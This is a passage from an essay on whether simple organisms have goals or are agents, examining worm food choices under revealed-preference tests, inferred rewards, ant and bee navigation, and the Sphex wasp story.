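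*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) takes an intermediate position, treating agents as a special class of goal-directed systems. It describes a goal-directed system as one in which something small moves inside a larger field that directs it. A bacterium in a gradient seems to be a clear example. If so, climbing the gradient makes the bacterium goal-directed but isn't enough to make it an agent. This is consistent with the experiments, since changing the field changes where the cell goes, but a defender of the rule would expect the same result.

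Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, sets a higher standard for agency. He says a robot lawnmower also has a goal, but its designer gave it that goal, and natural selection may have fixed a bacterium's behaviour in the same way. He looks for agency where an organism's inherited goals conflict and don't determine what it should do. His example is a gazelle that is feeding when a lion approaches. It has one mechanism for eating and another for running away, and if neither clearly overrides the other, the gazelle itself has to decide what to do.

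Desmond also applies this to chemotaxis, and points out that how strongly a chemical attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how well they grow on it, which is surprising. This is evidence against the idea that they maximise growth. It is much weaker evidence that they weigh one goal against another, because we would also expect a loose link if they follow proxies for growth.

Desmond's view suggests an experiment in which cells are placed where one attractant increases to the left and another to the right. The device description predicts that the signals from the different receptors will combine, that the cell will follow the total, and that any remaining variation will be noise. Desmond's model predicts that genetically identical cells will sometimes choose differently, and that their choices will make sense given each cell's own circumstances, such as its energy reserves. Differences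 alone would not be enough to support his model, because he doesn't count random choices as agency, and identical *E. coli* cells already differ a good deal. Their CheA fluctuates over about ten seconds even in a constant environment. If the choices did follow the energy reserves, a defender of the device description could add the reserves to the list of inputs. Desmond accepts that no general rule will settle such cases.

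Critics think the whole discussion is a mistake. They hold that biologists need to explain goal-directed behaviour, that natural selection does so, and that calling the organism an agent produces no testable predictions. The work on *E. coli* mostly supports their view of the word "agent", because it is hard to name a chemotaxis experiment whose result would have surprised one side and not the other.

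But the critics' complaint doesn't apply to particular goals. Adler could test whether *E. coli* is looking for food, and the hypothesis failed in several ways. The hypothesis that *A. brasilense* seeks energy passed the corresponding tests, though it could have failed any of them.

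## Nematodes choosing between foods

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria in rotting fruit and stems. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Unlike *E. coli*, it can steer, and what it has eaten affects which bacteria it later prefers. Observers can therefore study how a worm trades one food off against another, as economists do with shoppers. Economists have a test for whether a set of purchases could come from someone maximising a utility function, and in 2023 a group of neuroscientists and economists applied it to worms' food choices.

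### A test that a shopper can fail

Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. A week later the prices have swapped, and she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges, again for $8. In the first week, the second bundle would have cost 3 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $7, leaving $1 for another apple. If more fruit is always better, her choice reveals that she prefers 2 apples and 3 oranges to 3 apples and 2 oranges. In the second week, the first bundle would have cost 2 × $2 + 3 × $1 = $7, so that week's choice reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of each fruit can produce both purchases.

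On a graph of apples against oranges, the bundles that cost $8 at given prices lie on a straight line, called a budget line. Two purchases can contradict each other only if their budget lines cross. Three or more purchases can also contradict each other through a cycle of preferences, as in the money pump.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, excludes both kinds of contradiction. Bundle x is revealed at least as good as bundle y if somebody bought x when they could have afforded y, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. GARP then requires that they never buy y at prices where x would have cost less than they spent. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) gives a version of a theorem, going back to the economist Sydney Afriat, that choices satisfying GARP are consistent with maximising a continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of each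 good.

Unlike Shah's function, which can score whole histories, this one can score only how much of each good the shopper ends up with, and it must give larger amounts higher scores. An observer can therefore say in advance which purchases would count against the claim that someone maximises such a function.

### A worm between two streams

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, used two species of bacteria as the goods. They called *Comamonas* high-quality food and *Bacillus simplex* medium-quality food because worms grow faster on *Comamonas*. A small device held each worm by the middle of its body at the border between two streams, one with each food, and left its head free to swing from one stream to the other.

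A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and each contraction is called a pump. Katzen and colleagues treated pumps as money, and the number of pumps needed to swallow one bacterium as its price. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream halves that price, so they could change prices by diluting the food. A worm can't use the same pump in both streams, so it faces the trade-off that a budget imposes on a shopper. Electrodes recorded the pumps for 12 minutes while a camera tracked the worm's head. Because the total number of pumps varied a lot between worms, the analysis used the fraction of its pumps that each worm used on each food.

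The worms responded to both the quality and the density of the food. When the two foods were equally dense, they made more than half their pumps on the better one. That share fell as the better food became more dilute, and at its lowest density they made most of their pumps on the other food. Worms that had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods favoured the better food more strongly at the same densities.

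A separate experiment, with the same food in both streams, measured how consumption depended on price. When the price was doubled by halving the food's density, consumption fell to about a quarter, and Katzen and colleagues concluded that worms obey the law of demand. But part of that fall is automatic, because a worm that pumped at a constant rate, regardless of price, would also get half as much food.

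For the GARP test, Katzen and colleagues used seven pairs of densities, which gave seven budget lines. They averaged the choices of all the worms on each line and found no violations, among either trained or untrained worms. They also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (β × H^ρ + (1 − β) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ).

H and M are the amounts of high- and medium-quality food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ sets how readily one food substitutes for the other. If ρ is 1, the foods are perfect substitutes, and a maximiser will normally eat only the better-value food. The lower ρ is, the more the function favours a mixture. The function fitted the averages closely, and both β and ρ were higher for trained worms. Katzen and colleagues concluded that worms behave as if they maintain a representation of subjective value and try to maximise it.

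### How easy the test was to pass

Passing a test is weak evidence for a theory if almost any behaviour would pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that a pass may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". One way to tell is to calculate how often an imaginary shopper without preferences would pass. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed a shopper who picks a random point on each budget line. The power of the test is the probability that this shopper fails it.

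Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choosers would pass on their seven lines 87% of the time, so the power was only 13%. Two of the lines lay close to one axis, because the better food had to be very dilute to show that worms would switch to the poorer one. A pass on all seven lines favours a perfectly consistent chooser over a random one by 1 to 0.87, or about 1.15 to 1. Beatty and Crawford use a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten, which subtracts the share of possible choices that would pass from the share of subjects that did pass. The worms' average gets 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 on this measure. A score near 1 would require a perfect pass rate on a test that almost all possible choices would fail.

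Some economists would also reverse the burden of proof. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly, and accept that she is roughly maximising utility only if her purchases make that assumption implausible. Merely passing the test on the seven lines would fall far short of making random behaviour implausible.

To deal with the low power, Katzen and colleagues used the set of eleven budget lines from *GARP for Kids*, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. They predicted how worms would choose on these lines from the curve that related the worms' choices to the ratio of the two densities, but they didn't test worms on the lines themselves. The predicted choices contained no violations, and when they added realistic noise, at least 98% of simulated groups passed.

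This prediction could hardly have failed, as they also prove. Their curve always rises, meaning that worms spend a larger fraction of their pumps on the better food as its relative density increases. When two budget lines cross, the better food is denser and the other food more dilute on one line than on the other. On that line, a worm that follows the curve spends a larger fraction of its pumps on the better food and gets more from each pump, so it ends up with more of that food. A contradiction would require it to end up with less, like the shopper who bought fewer apples when they were cheap. With only two goods, indirect contradictions cannot occur without direct ones, so any chooser with a rising curve passes the test on every possible set of budget lines.

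Even a flat curve is enough for a worm to count as maximising utility. Imagine a worm with no sense of smell that swings its head evenly and always spends half its pumps in each stream. Let its utility be the amount of one food multiplied by the amount of the other. If it spends a fraction f of its pumps on the first food, then for any given densities its utility is proportional to f × (1 − f), which is largest when f is a half. The worm therefore maximises an ordinary utility function on every budget line, although it knows nothing about either food.

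| Chooser | Passes on 7 lines | Passes on 11 lines |
|---|---|---|
| One random choice on each line | 87% | 6% |
| Half the pumps in each stream, always | 100% | 100% |
| The worms' fitted curve | 100% | 100% |

Averaging makes the problem worse. Each of the 203 worms faced only one budget line, because a long series of meals would have changed its appetite. One choice cannot be inconsistent with itself, so no individual worm could have failed the test. The choices found to be consistent are averages over different worms, between 6 and 28 on each line. If fifteen worms each chose at random, their average would usually be close to a half, as it is for worms without a sense of smell. Groups of random worms would therefore pass the test on the eleven lines much more than 6% of the time.

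Katzen and colleagues' worms were clearly not choosing at random, since their choices varied strongly with food density and training. But the curve alone shows this, and the GARP test adds almost no further evidence.

The fitted utility function adds nothing either. A worm that maximises it will divide its pumps so that

f / (1 − f) = c × (density of better food / density of other food)^(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

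where c depends only on β and ρ. The S-shaped curve that Katzen and colleagues had fitted earlier, with no utility in it, rearranges to the same equation, with 1/k as the exponent, where k sets how gradually the curve rises. Each version has two numbers to fit, and each pair of numbers can be converted into the other. "The worm maximises this utility function" and "the worm divides its pumps according to this curve" are therefore the same prediction for every pair of densities. The good fit shows that the S-shaped curve describes worms well. It is weak evidence that worms and human consumers have anything deeper in common.

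### What the worm might be maximising

GARP cannot identify what a system is maximising, but the worms' choices exclude some candidates, because they ate some of both foods at every pair of densities offered. A worm maximising its intake of the better food would have stayed in that stream, and one maximising its total intake would have stayed in the denser stream. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one, so a worm maximising growth would have eaten only the poorer food whenever its stream was more than about 16% denser.

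Katzen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The two foods may contain different nutrients, or a worm may keep checking the other stream in case something better arrives. It may also be unable to stop, because its head swings from side to side whenever it crawls. If that is the reason, the function assigns higher utility to mixtures because of how a worm moves, not because of what it wants. At one pair of densities the trained worms came close to eating only one food, so the swinging doesn't force an even split, but it could still explain why they kept eating some of the other. Testing these ideas would require an experiment in which staying in one stream takes no steering, or in which the two foods have the same nutrients.

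### Head bends and a sensory neuron

The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods. Their preference came from how long they spent in each, which depended on how far they bent their heads to each side. A worm crawls in a wave, and when a good smell gets stronger during a bend to one side, the worm bends further that way. Biologists call this way of steering klinotaxis.

A pair of sensory neurons called AWC seemed a likely source of the signal, because it becomes active when food disappears and earlier work had shown that activating it artificially cuts a head bend short. Katzen and colleagues recorded from one AWC neuron while switching the liquid at the worm's nose between the two foods every two seconds. The neuron became more active at each switch to the poorer food, even though food was always present. In separate recordings of single switches, the response was larger in trained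 worms. Training had no detectable effect in mutants without the normal form of a gene that AWC and another pair of neurons need, though untrained mutants still preferred the better food.

AWC's response did not follow the fitted utility across the seven pairs of densities, as it should have if AWC encoded utility. It also did not follow the worms' preference for the better food, the value of either food, or any of the other economic quantities that Katzen and colleagues tried. The response was largest when the two foods were about equally dense and smaller when either was much denser. The researchers suggest that AWC signals the differences in quality that the worm has learned, which matter most when density doesn't distinguish the foods. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the others had failed. AWC is also only one of 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to bacteria,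 so utility could still correspond to the combined activity of several pairs.

However, the behaviour does not require such a signal. Katzen and colleagues propose a model in which neurons that respond to the loss of food shorten a bend, and neurons that respond to its arrival lengthen it. If their combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the two streams, the worm's curve will rise and its choices will satisfy GARP, even if no part of the worm computes how good a mixture is.

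### Whether the worm stores a value

Feeding changes a worm in a way that persists afterwards. In a small T-shaped maze with one food at the end of each arm, trained worms were more likely than untrained ones to go to the better food first. (A poison in each food patch stopped the worms where they arrived, so the count included only first approaches.) Mutants with very little dopamine showed no effect of training. The change could be a record that one food is better, or only a greater sensitivity to its smell. Katzen and colleagues say their results don't exclude the second possibility.

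A later experiment by the same laboratory changed what the worms got from a food without changing its smell. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, grew *Comamonas* with an antibiotic that makes the cells long and hard to swallow. The long cells had the same nutrients as normal ones, and worms at first approached both equally often. But worms raised on the long cells stored less fat, although they pumped just as fast.

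When worms could move freely between a patch of each kind, slightly more of them ended up on the normal bacteria, roughly 55 to 45. The difference reversed when the long bacteria were twice as dense, and disappeared when they were one and a half times as dense. Millet and colleagues inferred that worms value the long bacteria two thirds as much as the normal kind. They predicted that worms would also be indifferent at densities of 2 and 3, and of 0.5 and 0.75, and they were, in more than a hundred trials of each.

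This is a better test than the eleven budget lines because the worms faced the new densities and could have shown a preference. The result also counts against the idea that smell alone determines which food worms end up on. Millet and colleagues compare the behaviour to effort discounting, in which an animal values a reward less because it is harder to get. A simpler explanation is that each pump brings in about two thirds as much food from the long bacteria, so a worm that responded only to its intake would be indifferent at the same densities.

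Millet and colleagues then filmed single worms with a single patch. Worms left the long bacteria sooner than normal bacteria, but returned just as readily. The rule "leave sooner when less food is coming in" explains both results without requiring a worm to compare the two patches or remember that one was worse. If the worms had stored a lower value for the long bacteria, and that value guided their approach, they should have been slower to return. The films lasted only 15 minutes and the worms had nowhere else to eat, so this doesn't exclude slower learning, like that of the worms that trained for a day.

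Leaving and approaching also depend on different neurons. Brissette, Ficaro and colleagues (2024), in *Chemosensory detection of polyamine metabolites guides C. elegans to nutritive microbes*, found that worms rarely leave patches of nutritious *E. coli* and often leave patches of a harmful species, *Enterococcus faecalis*. Silencing a pair of neurons called AIB made worms much worse at finding the *E. coli*, but no more likely to leave once they were there. Their preference would therefore seem weaker if measured by approach but unchanged if measured by how long they stayed. A single stored value could still drive both behaviours through separate pathways. To show that one exists, experimenters would have to change it and find that approaching, staying and pumping all shifted to match. Such a common scale is easier to look for in rats.

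Brissette and colleagues also found that the worms are attracted to polyamines, chemicals that *E. coli* releases and *E. faecalis* hardly produces. Polyamines are thus a proxy for good food, but an imperfect one. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Serratia marcescens*, which can infect and kill worms, also attract worms that have never encountered them, and the attractive species make more of one polyamine than the unattractive ones do. Worms can learn to avoid harmful bacteria after becoming ill, whereas *E. coli* cells have no comparable way of learning to avoid a misleading attractant.

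*Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* (Haley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that worms foraging among small, dilute patches of food at first rejected several of them. Someone who knew only that worms seek food would not expect this. A worm looking for the best food available might well behave this way, but so would one that stayed only when a patch was dense enough compared with those it had recently met. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to vary what lies beyond the patch without changing what the worm has already encountered.

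### Smells that form a cycle

Katzen and colleagues offered only two foods, so their worms could not have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) looked for such cycles with smells and salts that attract worms. Several strengths of seven substances, plus plain liquid, made 28 options and 378 pairs. For each pair, they put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish and counted how many went to each option.

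In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred whichever option was more attractive on its own. This is perhaps the best evidence that attributing values to worms is useful. A list of 28 numbers predicts most of the 378 results, whereas a table of the worms' responses would need an entry for every pair. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because 66 of the pairs compared an option with plain liquid or a weaker dose of itself.

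The exceptions included a reliable cycle in which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Among 243 sets of three different substances with clear results, only 3% formed such a cycle.

A group's majority choices can form a cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one worm ranks three smells A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Iwanir and colleagues tested for stable differences between worms by giving the few that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl the same choice again. If those worms had ranked trimethylthiazole higher, they should have repeated their choice, but most went to diacetyl. The group average therefore wasn't masking a stable minority with the opposite preference.

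A pair of sensory neurons called AWA, which respond to both smells, causes this. When the air contained enough diacetyl, worms avoided trimethylthiazole instead of approaching it, but trimethylthiazole in the air did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor kept approaching trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present. So a worm's attraction to one smell can depend on which other smells are present, and one fixed number for each smell cannot represent that.

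*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) examined how adding a third smell affects worms' choice between two others. If each smell has a fixed value, the third should not change how worms divide between the first two, and in most combinations it didn't. It did when the third smell acted on a neuron that also detected the worms' favourite of the first two but not the other. For example, adding butanone could make worms that preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine switch to pyrazine.

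Their explanation is that a neuron exposed to two smells responds less to each. In a simple version of such a model, a neuron's response to smell A is A/(1 + A + C), where A and C are the strengths of the two smells. If benzaldehyde has strength 4, a neuron's response to it is 0.8 without butanone and 0.4 with butanone at strength 5. Benzaldehyde acts on two neurons and butanone on only one of them, so adding butanone lowers the average response to benzaldehyde from 0.8 to 0.6. The worm would therefore prefer benzaldehyde to a third smell with a steady response of 0.7 before butanone was added, but would prefer the third smell afterwards.

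Cohen and colleagues tested this in mutants where both neurons are of the kind that detects butanone, and found that less butanone was enough to reverse the preference. The model also predicted that a combination of smells they hadn't yet tried would have a weak effect by acting on the other neuron. They found this effect at the highest concentration.

A utility function can still fit the worms' choices if benzaldehyde with butanone nearby counts as a different outcome from benzaldehyde alone. The combination might be a sign of something bad, but Cohen and colleagues found that worms preferred a mixture of the two to benzaldehyde alone. Cohen and colleagues also note that apparently inconsistent choices can bring in the most energy in the long run if food sources come and go, though too little is known about the worm's natural surroundings to test this. Redefining the outcomes will always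 restore consistency, but an observer has to know which neurons detect the smells to know in advance which smells need it. For these choices, a list of values is a good first approximation, and a description of the neurons predicts where it fails.

### Inferring rewards from tracks

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, recorded how worms moved and calculated which rewards would explain the movement, rather than choosing a goal and testing it. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds good behaviour.

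Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method to temperature. Worms that have grown up with plenty of food at 20 °C will move towards 20 °C on a plate that is warm at one end and cool at the other. Worms kept at 20 °C without food move away from that temperature. The researchers tracked worms for an hour on three plates, which ranged from 14 to 20, 17 to 23 and 20 to 26 °C. They described a worm's situation by two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing, because a worm can sense both but has no map of the plate.

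The method also needs an assumption about what a worm would do if it wanted nothing. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that it would keep going in the same direction with some random wobble. Their model is then

probability of next situation ∝ (probability without any goal) × e^(value of next situation),

where the value includes rewards expected later. If two situations are equally likely without a goal, and the first has a value that is higher by ln 3, the worm will end up in the first three times as often. The calculation finds the values that make the recorded tracks most probable, with a penalty for values that jump about between similar situations.

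For fed worms, the highest value was at a steady 20 °C. At other temperatures, the value was higher when the temperature was moving toward 20 °C. A constant temperature also had a high value, even far from 20 °C, which matches the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, 20 °C had a lower value than the temperatures around it, and the direction of change no longer mattered. Worms without the AFD neurons, a pair that senses changes in temperature, moved toward the cold and also ignored the direction of change.

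These values have empirical content because the model gives each situation one number, regardless of where the worm came from, and many ways of moving would not fit such a model. On tracks that Yamaguchi and colleagues had left out of the calculation, values based on temperature and its rate of change predicted the next step better than values based on temperature alone. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25 °C gathered near 20 °C. When the researchers scrambled the temperature records a thousand times, the two main patterns in the values were significantly stronger in the real data than in the scrambled data (p < 0.001 for each).

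All these comparisons are between versions of the value model, or between real and random movement. None compares the value model with a device description of similar length, although Yamaguchi and colleagues provide one when they liken fed worms to an engineer's controller that responds to both the error in temperature and its rate of change. The rule "turn so as to warm up when below 20 °C and cool down when above it" covers much of the content of the fed worms' inferred values. Those values also depend on the assumption about aimless movement. If worms naturally wandered in some other way, the same tracks would imply different rewards, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating the planner from the reward. Because the inferred reward depends on the rate of temperature change as well as the temperature, part of it describes how the worm travels. Following lines of equal temperature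 appears as something that worms value, although it may be only a by-product of how they steer.

The values could still be worth using if they predicted new behavior. All the worms in the study had grown up at 20 °C. If the same values, shifted up by three degrees, predicted how worms raised at 23 °C move, they would have predicted tracks that weren't used to calculate them. But the controller would make the same prediction with its target moved to 23 °C, so this result would support a target temperature without showing that the worm assigns values to anything. To distinguish the two descriptions, an experiment could make reaching the target unpleasant, for example by having worms cross a chemical they dislike. The controller has no term for the chemical, while a worm that weighed one thing against another should accept more of it to reach a temperature that it had learned to associate with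 better food.

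## Ants, bees, wasps and flies finding their way

A worm crawling towards 20 °C can sense the temperature all the way. A desert ant walking home across a North African salt pan often can't see or smell anything that marks its nest, yet it gets there in a nearly straight line, so it must be using stored information. Researchers have worked out what that information is by moving ants to the wrong place and changing the length of their legs.

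### An ant's way home

Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage alone, and *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* mentions trips of up to 1,200 metres. An ant that has found food goes straight back to the nest instead of retracing its winding route. It does this by path integration, adding up the direction and length of each stretch as it walks. The running total is a "home vector", the direction and distance of the nest. The ant gets its directions mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

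Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north before it finds food. Its home vector is 30 metres west plus 40 metres south, which makes

√(30² + 40²) = 50 metres,

in a direction 37 degrees west of south. The vector shrinks as the ant walks home, and when it reaches zero the ant should be at the nest. Now suppose that somebody picks the ant up at the food and puts it down 100 metres further east. The total includes only the ant's own walking, so the vector stays the same, and the ant should run 50 metres and stop 100 metres east of its nest.

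Displaced ants run to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them. They then search in a spiral around that place, as ants also do when they miss the nest on an ordinary trip (Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf, 2020, *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant*). An error of 5 degrees over 50 metres would make an ant miss the entrance by more than 4 metres, so even an undisturbed ant needs a way to search.

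Researchers often run these experiments in narrow channels, which leave only the distance to measure (e.g. Sommer and Wehner, 2003, *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*). In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf used channels to find out how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. Each ant then ran "home" in a second channel with no nest, and the researchers noted where it began to search for the nest. Later they returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs.

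| Legs | Changed at the feeder | Changed before setting out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | (unchanged) |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

These are median distances for groups of 25 ants. An ant that walks out on normal legs and back on stilts takes about the right number of strides, but the strides are longer, so it walks too far. When an ant makes both journeys on stilts, the error cancels. Ants probably don't count, but something in them adds up strides.

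If the ants measure distance by their strides, they should overshoot on stilts, but by less than they did. In other ants, stilts lengthened the stride by about 14%, which would put the search at 11.6 metres, whereas the ants searched at 15.3. Wittlinger and his colleagues got closer, to 14.25 metres, by assuming a running speed that only the fastest ants on stilts came near. The main alternative, that the ants measure time, fits much worse, because the ants on stilts ran slightly slower than normal ones and so would have stopped a little short. *Cataglyphis* can also measure distance from the movement of the ground across its eyes, as *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes, but in an earlier experiment this had less than 8% of the effect it would have had if the ants had relied on it alone.

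"Reduce the stored vector to zero, then search" fits the ants' behaviour in both experiments, if the distance is measured in strides. "It wants to reach its nest" wrongly predicts where a displaced ant will go. An observer can explain the error by adding that the ant has a false belief about where the nest is, but this wrongly predicts that an ant that believes the nest is 10 metres away will stop after 10 metres, whatever the length of its legs. Strides are a reliable proxy for distance as long as nobody interferes with the ant's legs.

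This description is close to a device description, but it is much shorter than a list of routes because two numbers cover every outward path an ant could take. The vector predicts where an ant will start to search, but predicting where the search will stop requires knowing where the nest entrance is.

### Whether honeybees have a map

Honeybees also use path integration, but they can recover from the error it causes when someone moves them. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers trained bees to visit a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, caught them as they were about to leave, and carried them elsewhere in a dark box. Each bee first flew the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searched for a while, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then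 the hive. It could see neither when it began the straight flight.

Randolf Menzel and his colleagues in Berlin think that bees navigate with a cognitive map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, such a map is usually taken to require at least that the animal represents several places in a single coordinate system and can work out a path between any two of them. Cruse and Wehner (2011) disagreed in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*. They built an artificial neural network that navigates with path integration and separate landmark memories, without combining the places into a map.

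A bee can take some shortcuts without a map. Suppose it has learned that one feeder is 300 metres east of the hive and another is 400 metres north of the hive. At the first feeder, it can subtract that feeder's vector from the second's to get 300 metres west plus 400 metres north, a flight of 500 metres that it may never have made before. This requires only the two stored vectors and a correct running total of the bee's own movements. If the bee is carried to a new place in a dark box, its running total is wrong. Displaced bees must therefore be using something else to navigate, and researchers disagree about what it is.

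The bees might have linked landmarks to compass directions, so that at a certain pond, for example, they would fly south-west. In 2014, James Cheeseman, Menzel and their colleagues tested this by disrupting the bees' sense of time. A bee needs to know the time to use the sun as a compass, because the sun moves across the sky by about 15 degrees an hour on average. Six hours under anaesthetic slows or stops a bee's internal clock, so its compass could be wrong by about 90 degrees. Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads* (2014) reports that the bees started off in the wrong direction, but then corrected themselves and got home as quickly and accurately as bees with normal clocks.

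If the bees had relied on directions tied to the sun, the last part of their flight should have been wrong too. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* adds that the skyline was nearly flat, with no tall landmarks nearby, and concludes that the bees were guided by features on the ground whose position relative to the hive they knew. The biologist Fred Dyer told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence that the bees were not adding up vectors tied to the sun, but he was not convinced that bees have a map. Allen Cheung and colleagues raised a similar objection in a published reply. A bee doesn't need the sun or a map if it has learned to fly with a certain field edge on its left.

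That objection is harder to apply to bees that have never visited the food. A returning forager performs a waggle dance, in which the angle of the dance indicates the direction of the food and the duration of each waggle indicates its distance. The duration increases roughly linearly with distance to beyond a kilometre, according to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*. Menzel's group displaced bees that had only followed a dance. These bees flew the danced vector from the wrong starting point and then searched more in the direction of the real feeder, although they had no remembered view of it to guide them.

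This is probably the best evidence for a map, but a bee could also manage it by combining the danced vector with a landmark that reminded it of the way to the hive. Disrupting the internal clocks of bees displaced after following a dance would help distinguish these explanations. *Navigation outside of the box* adds that bees sometimes fly directly between a feeder they know and one they have learned about from a dance, and that how often they do this depends on how demanding the trip is. Bumblebees seem to need less than a map. *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* reproduces their routes between flowers with a simple rule for linking learned flights, and the real bees kept visiting a place after the researchers had removed its flower.

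More recent work has focused on memories between a single vector and a full map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall the right one at a familiar place. They consider both abilities necessary for a map built from vectors. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, sent honeybees through tunnels that took them off course. When the bees came out, they immediately turned towards where the food should have been. Their average direction was correct, but individual bees' directions varied widely.

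The bees needed no map for the detour, since they had made it themselves and could include it in their running totals. Running totals don't explain what displaced bees do, because those bees were carried to where they were released. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* offers a possible explanation. Its robot uses path integration to learn to judge the distance and direction of home from what it sees at various places. After that, it can head home using only a familiar view. Real bees' flights have the winding shape that such learning should produce, but only experiments that interfere with a bee's path integration could confirm that this is the cause.

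Nobody has yet shown that bees need a map in the full sense, but a single home vector is clearly not enough to explain how they navigate. Whether they have a map matters less for attributing a goal to them. "Get back to the hive" predicts where a displaced bee will end up and "fly the stored vector" does not, whether the bee uses a map or a few hundred remembered views. A map would make a difference when the bee crosses ground it has never seen between two places it knows.

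### The wasp that was supposed to repeat herself

The digger wasp *Sphex* became famous among philosophers as an insect that only appears to have a goal. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

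The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mindless routines. Dennett used the story for thirty years, most prominently in his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, which discusses the worry that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and collected the later attempts to repeat his experiment. These attempts, by George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, gave mixed results from the start.

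| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, several colonies | One wasp repeated the check 40 times, but in another colony wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex*, on three days | Pulled the prey straight in after about four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasps changed |
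| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up the search and 4 stopped for other reasons |

Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book that described the Peckhams' wasp immediately after Fabre's. He left out the Peckhams' wasp and didn't name Fabre, so his readers could not easily check the story.

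If the routine were as fixed as the story says, all the wasps would repeat the check for as long as the experiment lasted, but at least ten of Brockmann's did not. "She wants the cricket in the burrow" doesn't explain the behaviour very well either, since it gives no reason for twelve wasps to have checked fifteen times. An observer can defend that explanation only by finding a use for the check, and there are several candidates. Prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, parasites are often nearby, and some wasps go inside partly to turn round, so skipping the visit would mean learning a new manoeuvre.

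A quick check can be worth repeating many times. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes a minute and losing a cricket wastes five hours of work. Checking then saves time on average if the chance that it will save the cricket is above 1 in 300. But someone who chooses that chance after watching the wasp can justify any number of checks. An experimenter could test the explanation by varying the number of parasites around the burrow, or the width of its entrance, and seeing whether the number of checks changes.

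Baerends and his wife did a better experiment on another kind of visit. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several burrows at once and brings more caterpillars to each as its larva grows. Before bringing more, the wasp visits the burrow without carrying a caterpillar. The Baerendses replaced burrows with plaster ones so they could count the caterpillars inside and change their number. What a wasp found on this visit determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. The goal "keep the larva supplied" predicts this adjustment, while a fixed sequence of actions does not. A device description could still include the rule "bring more when few are left", but it would need a separate memory for each burrow.

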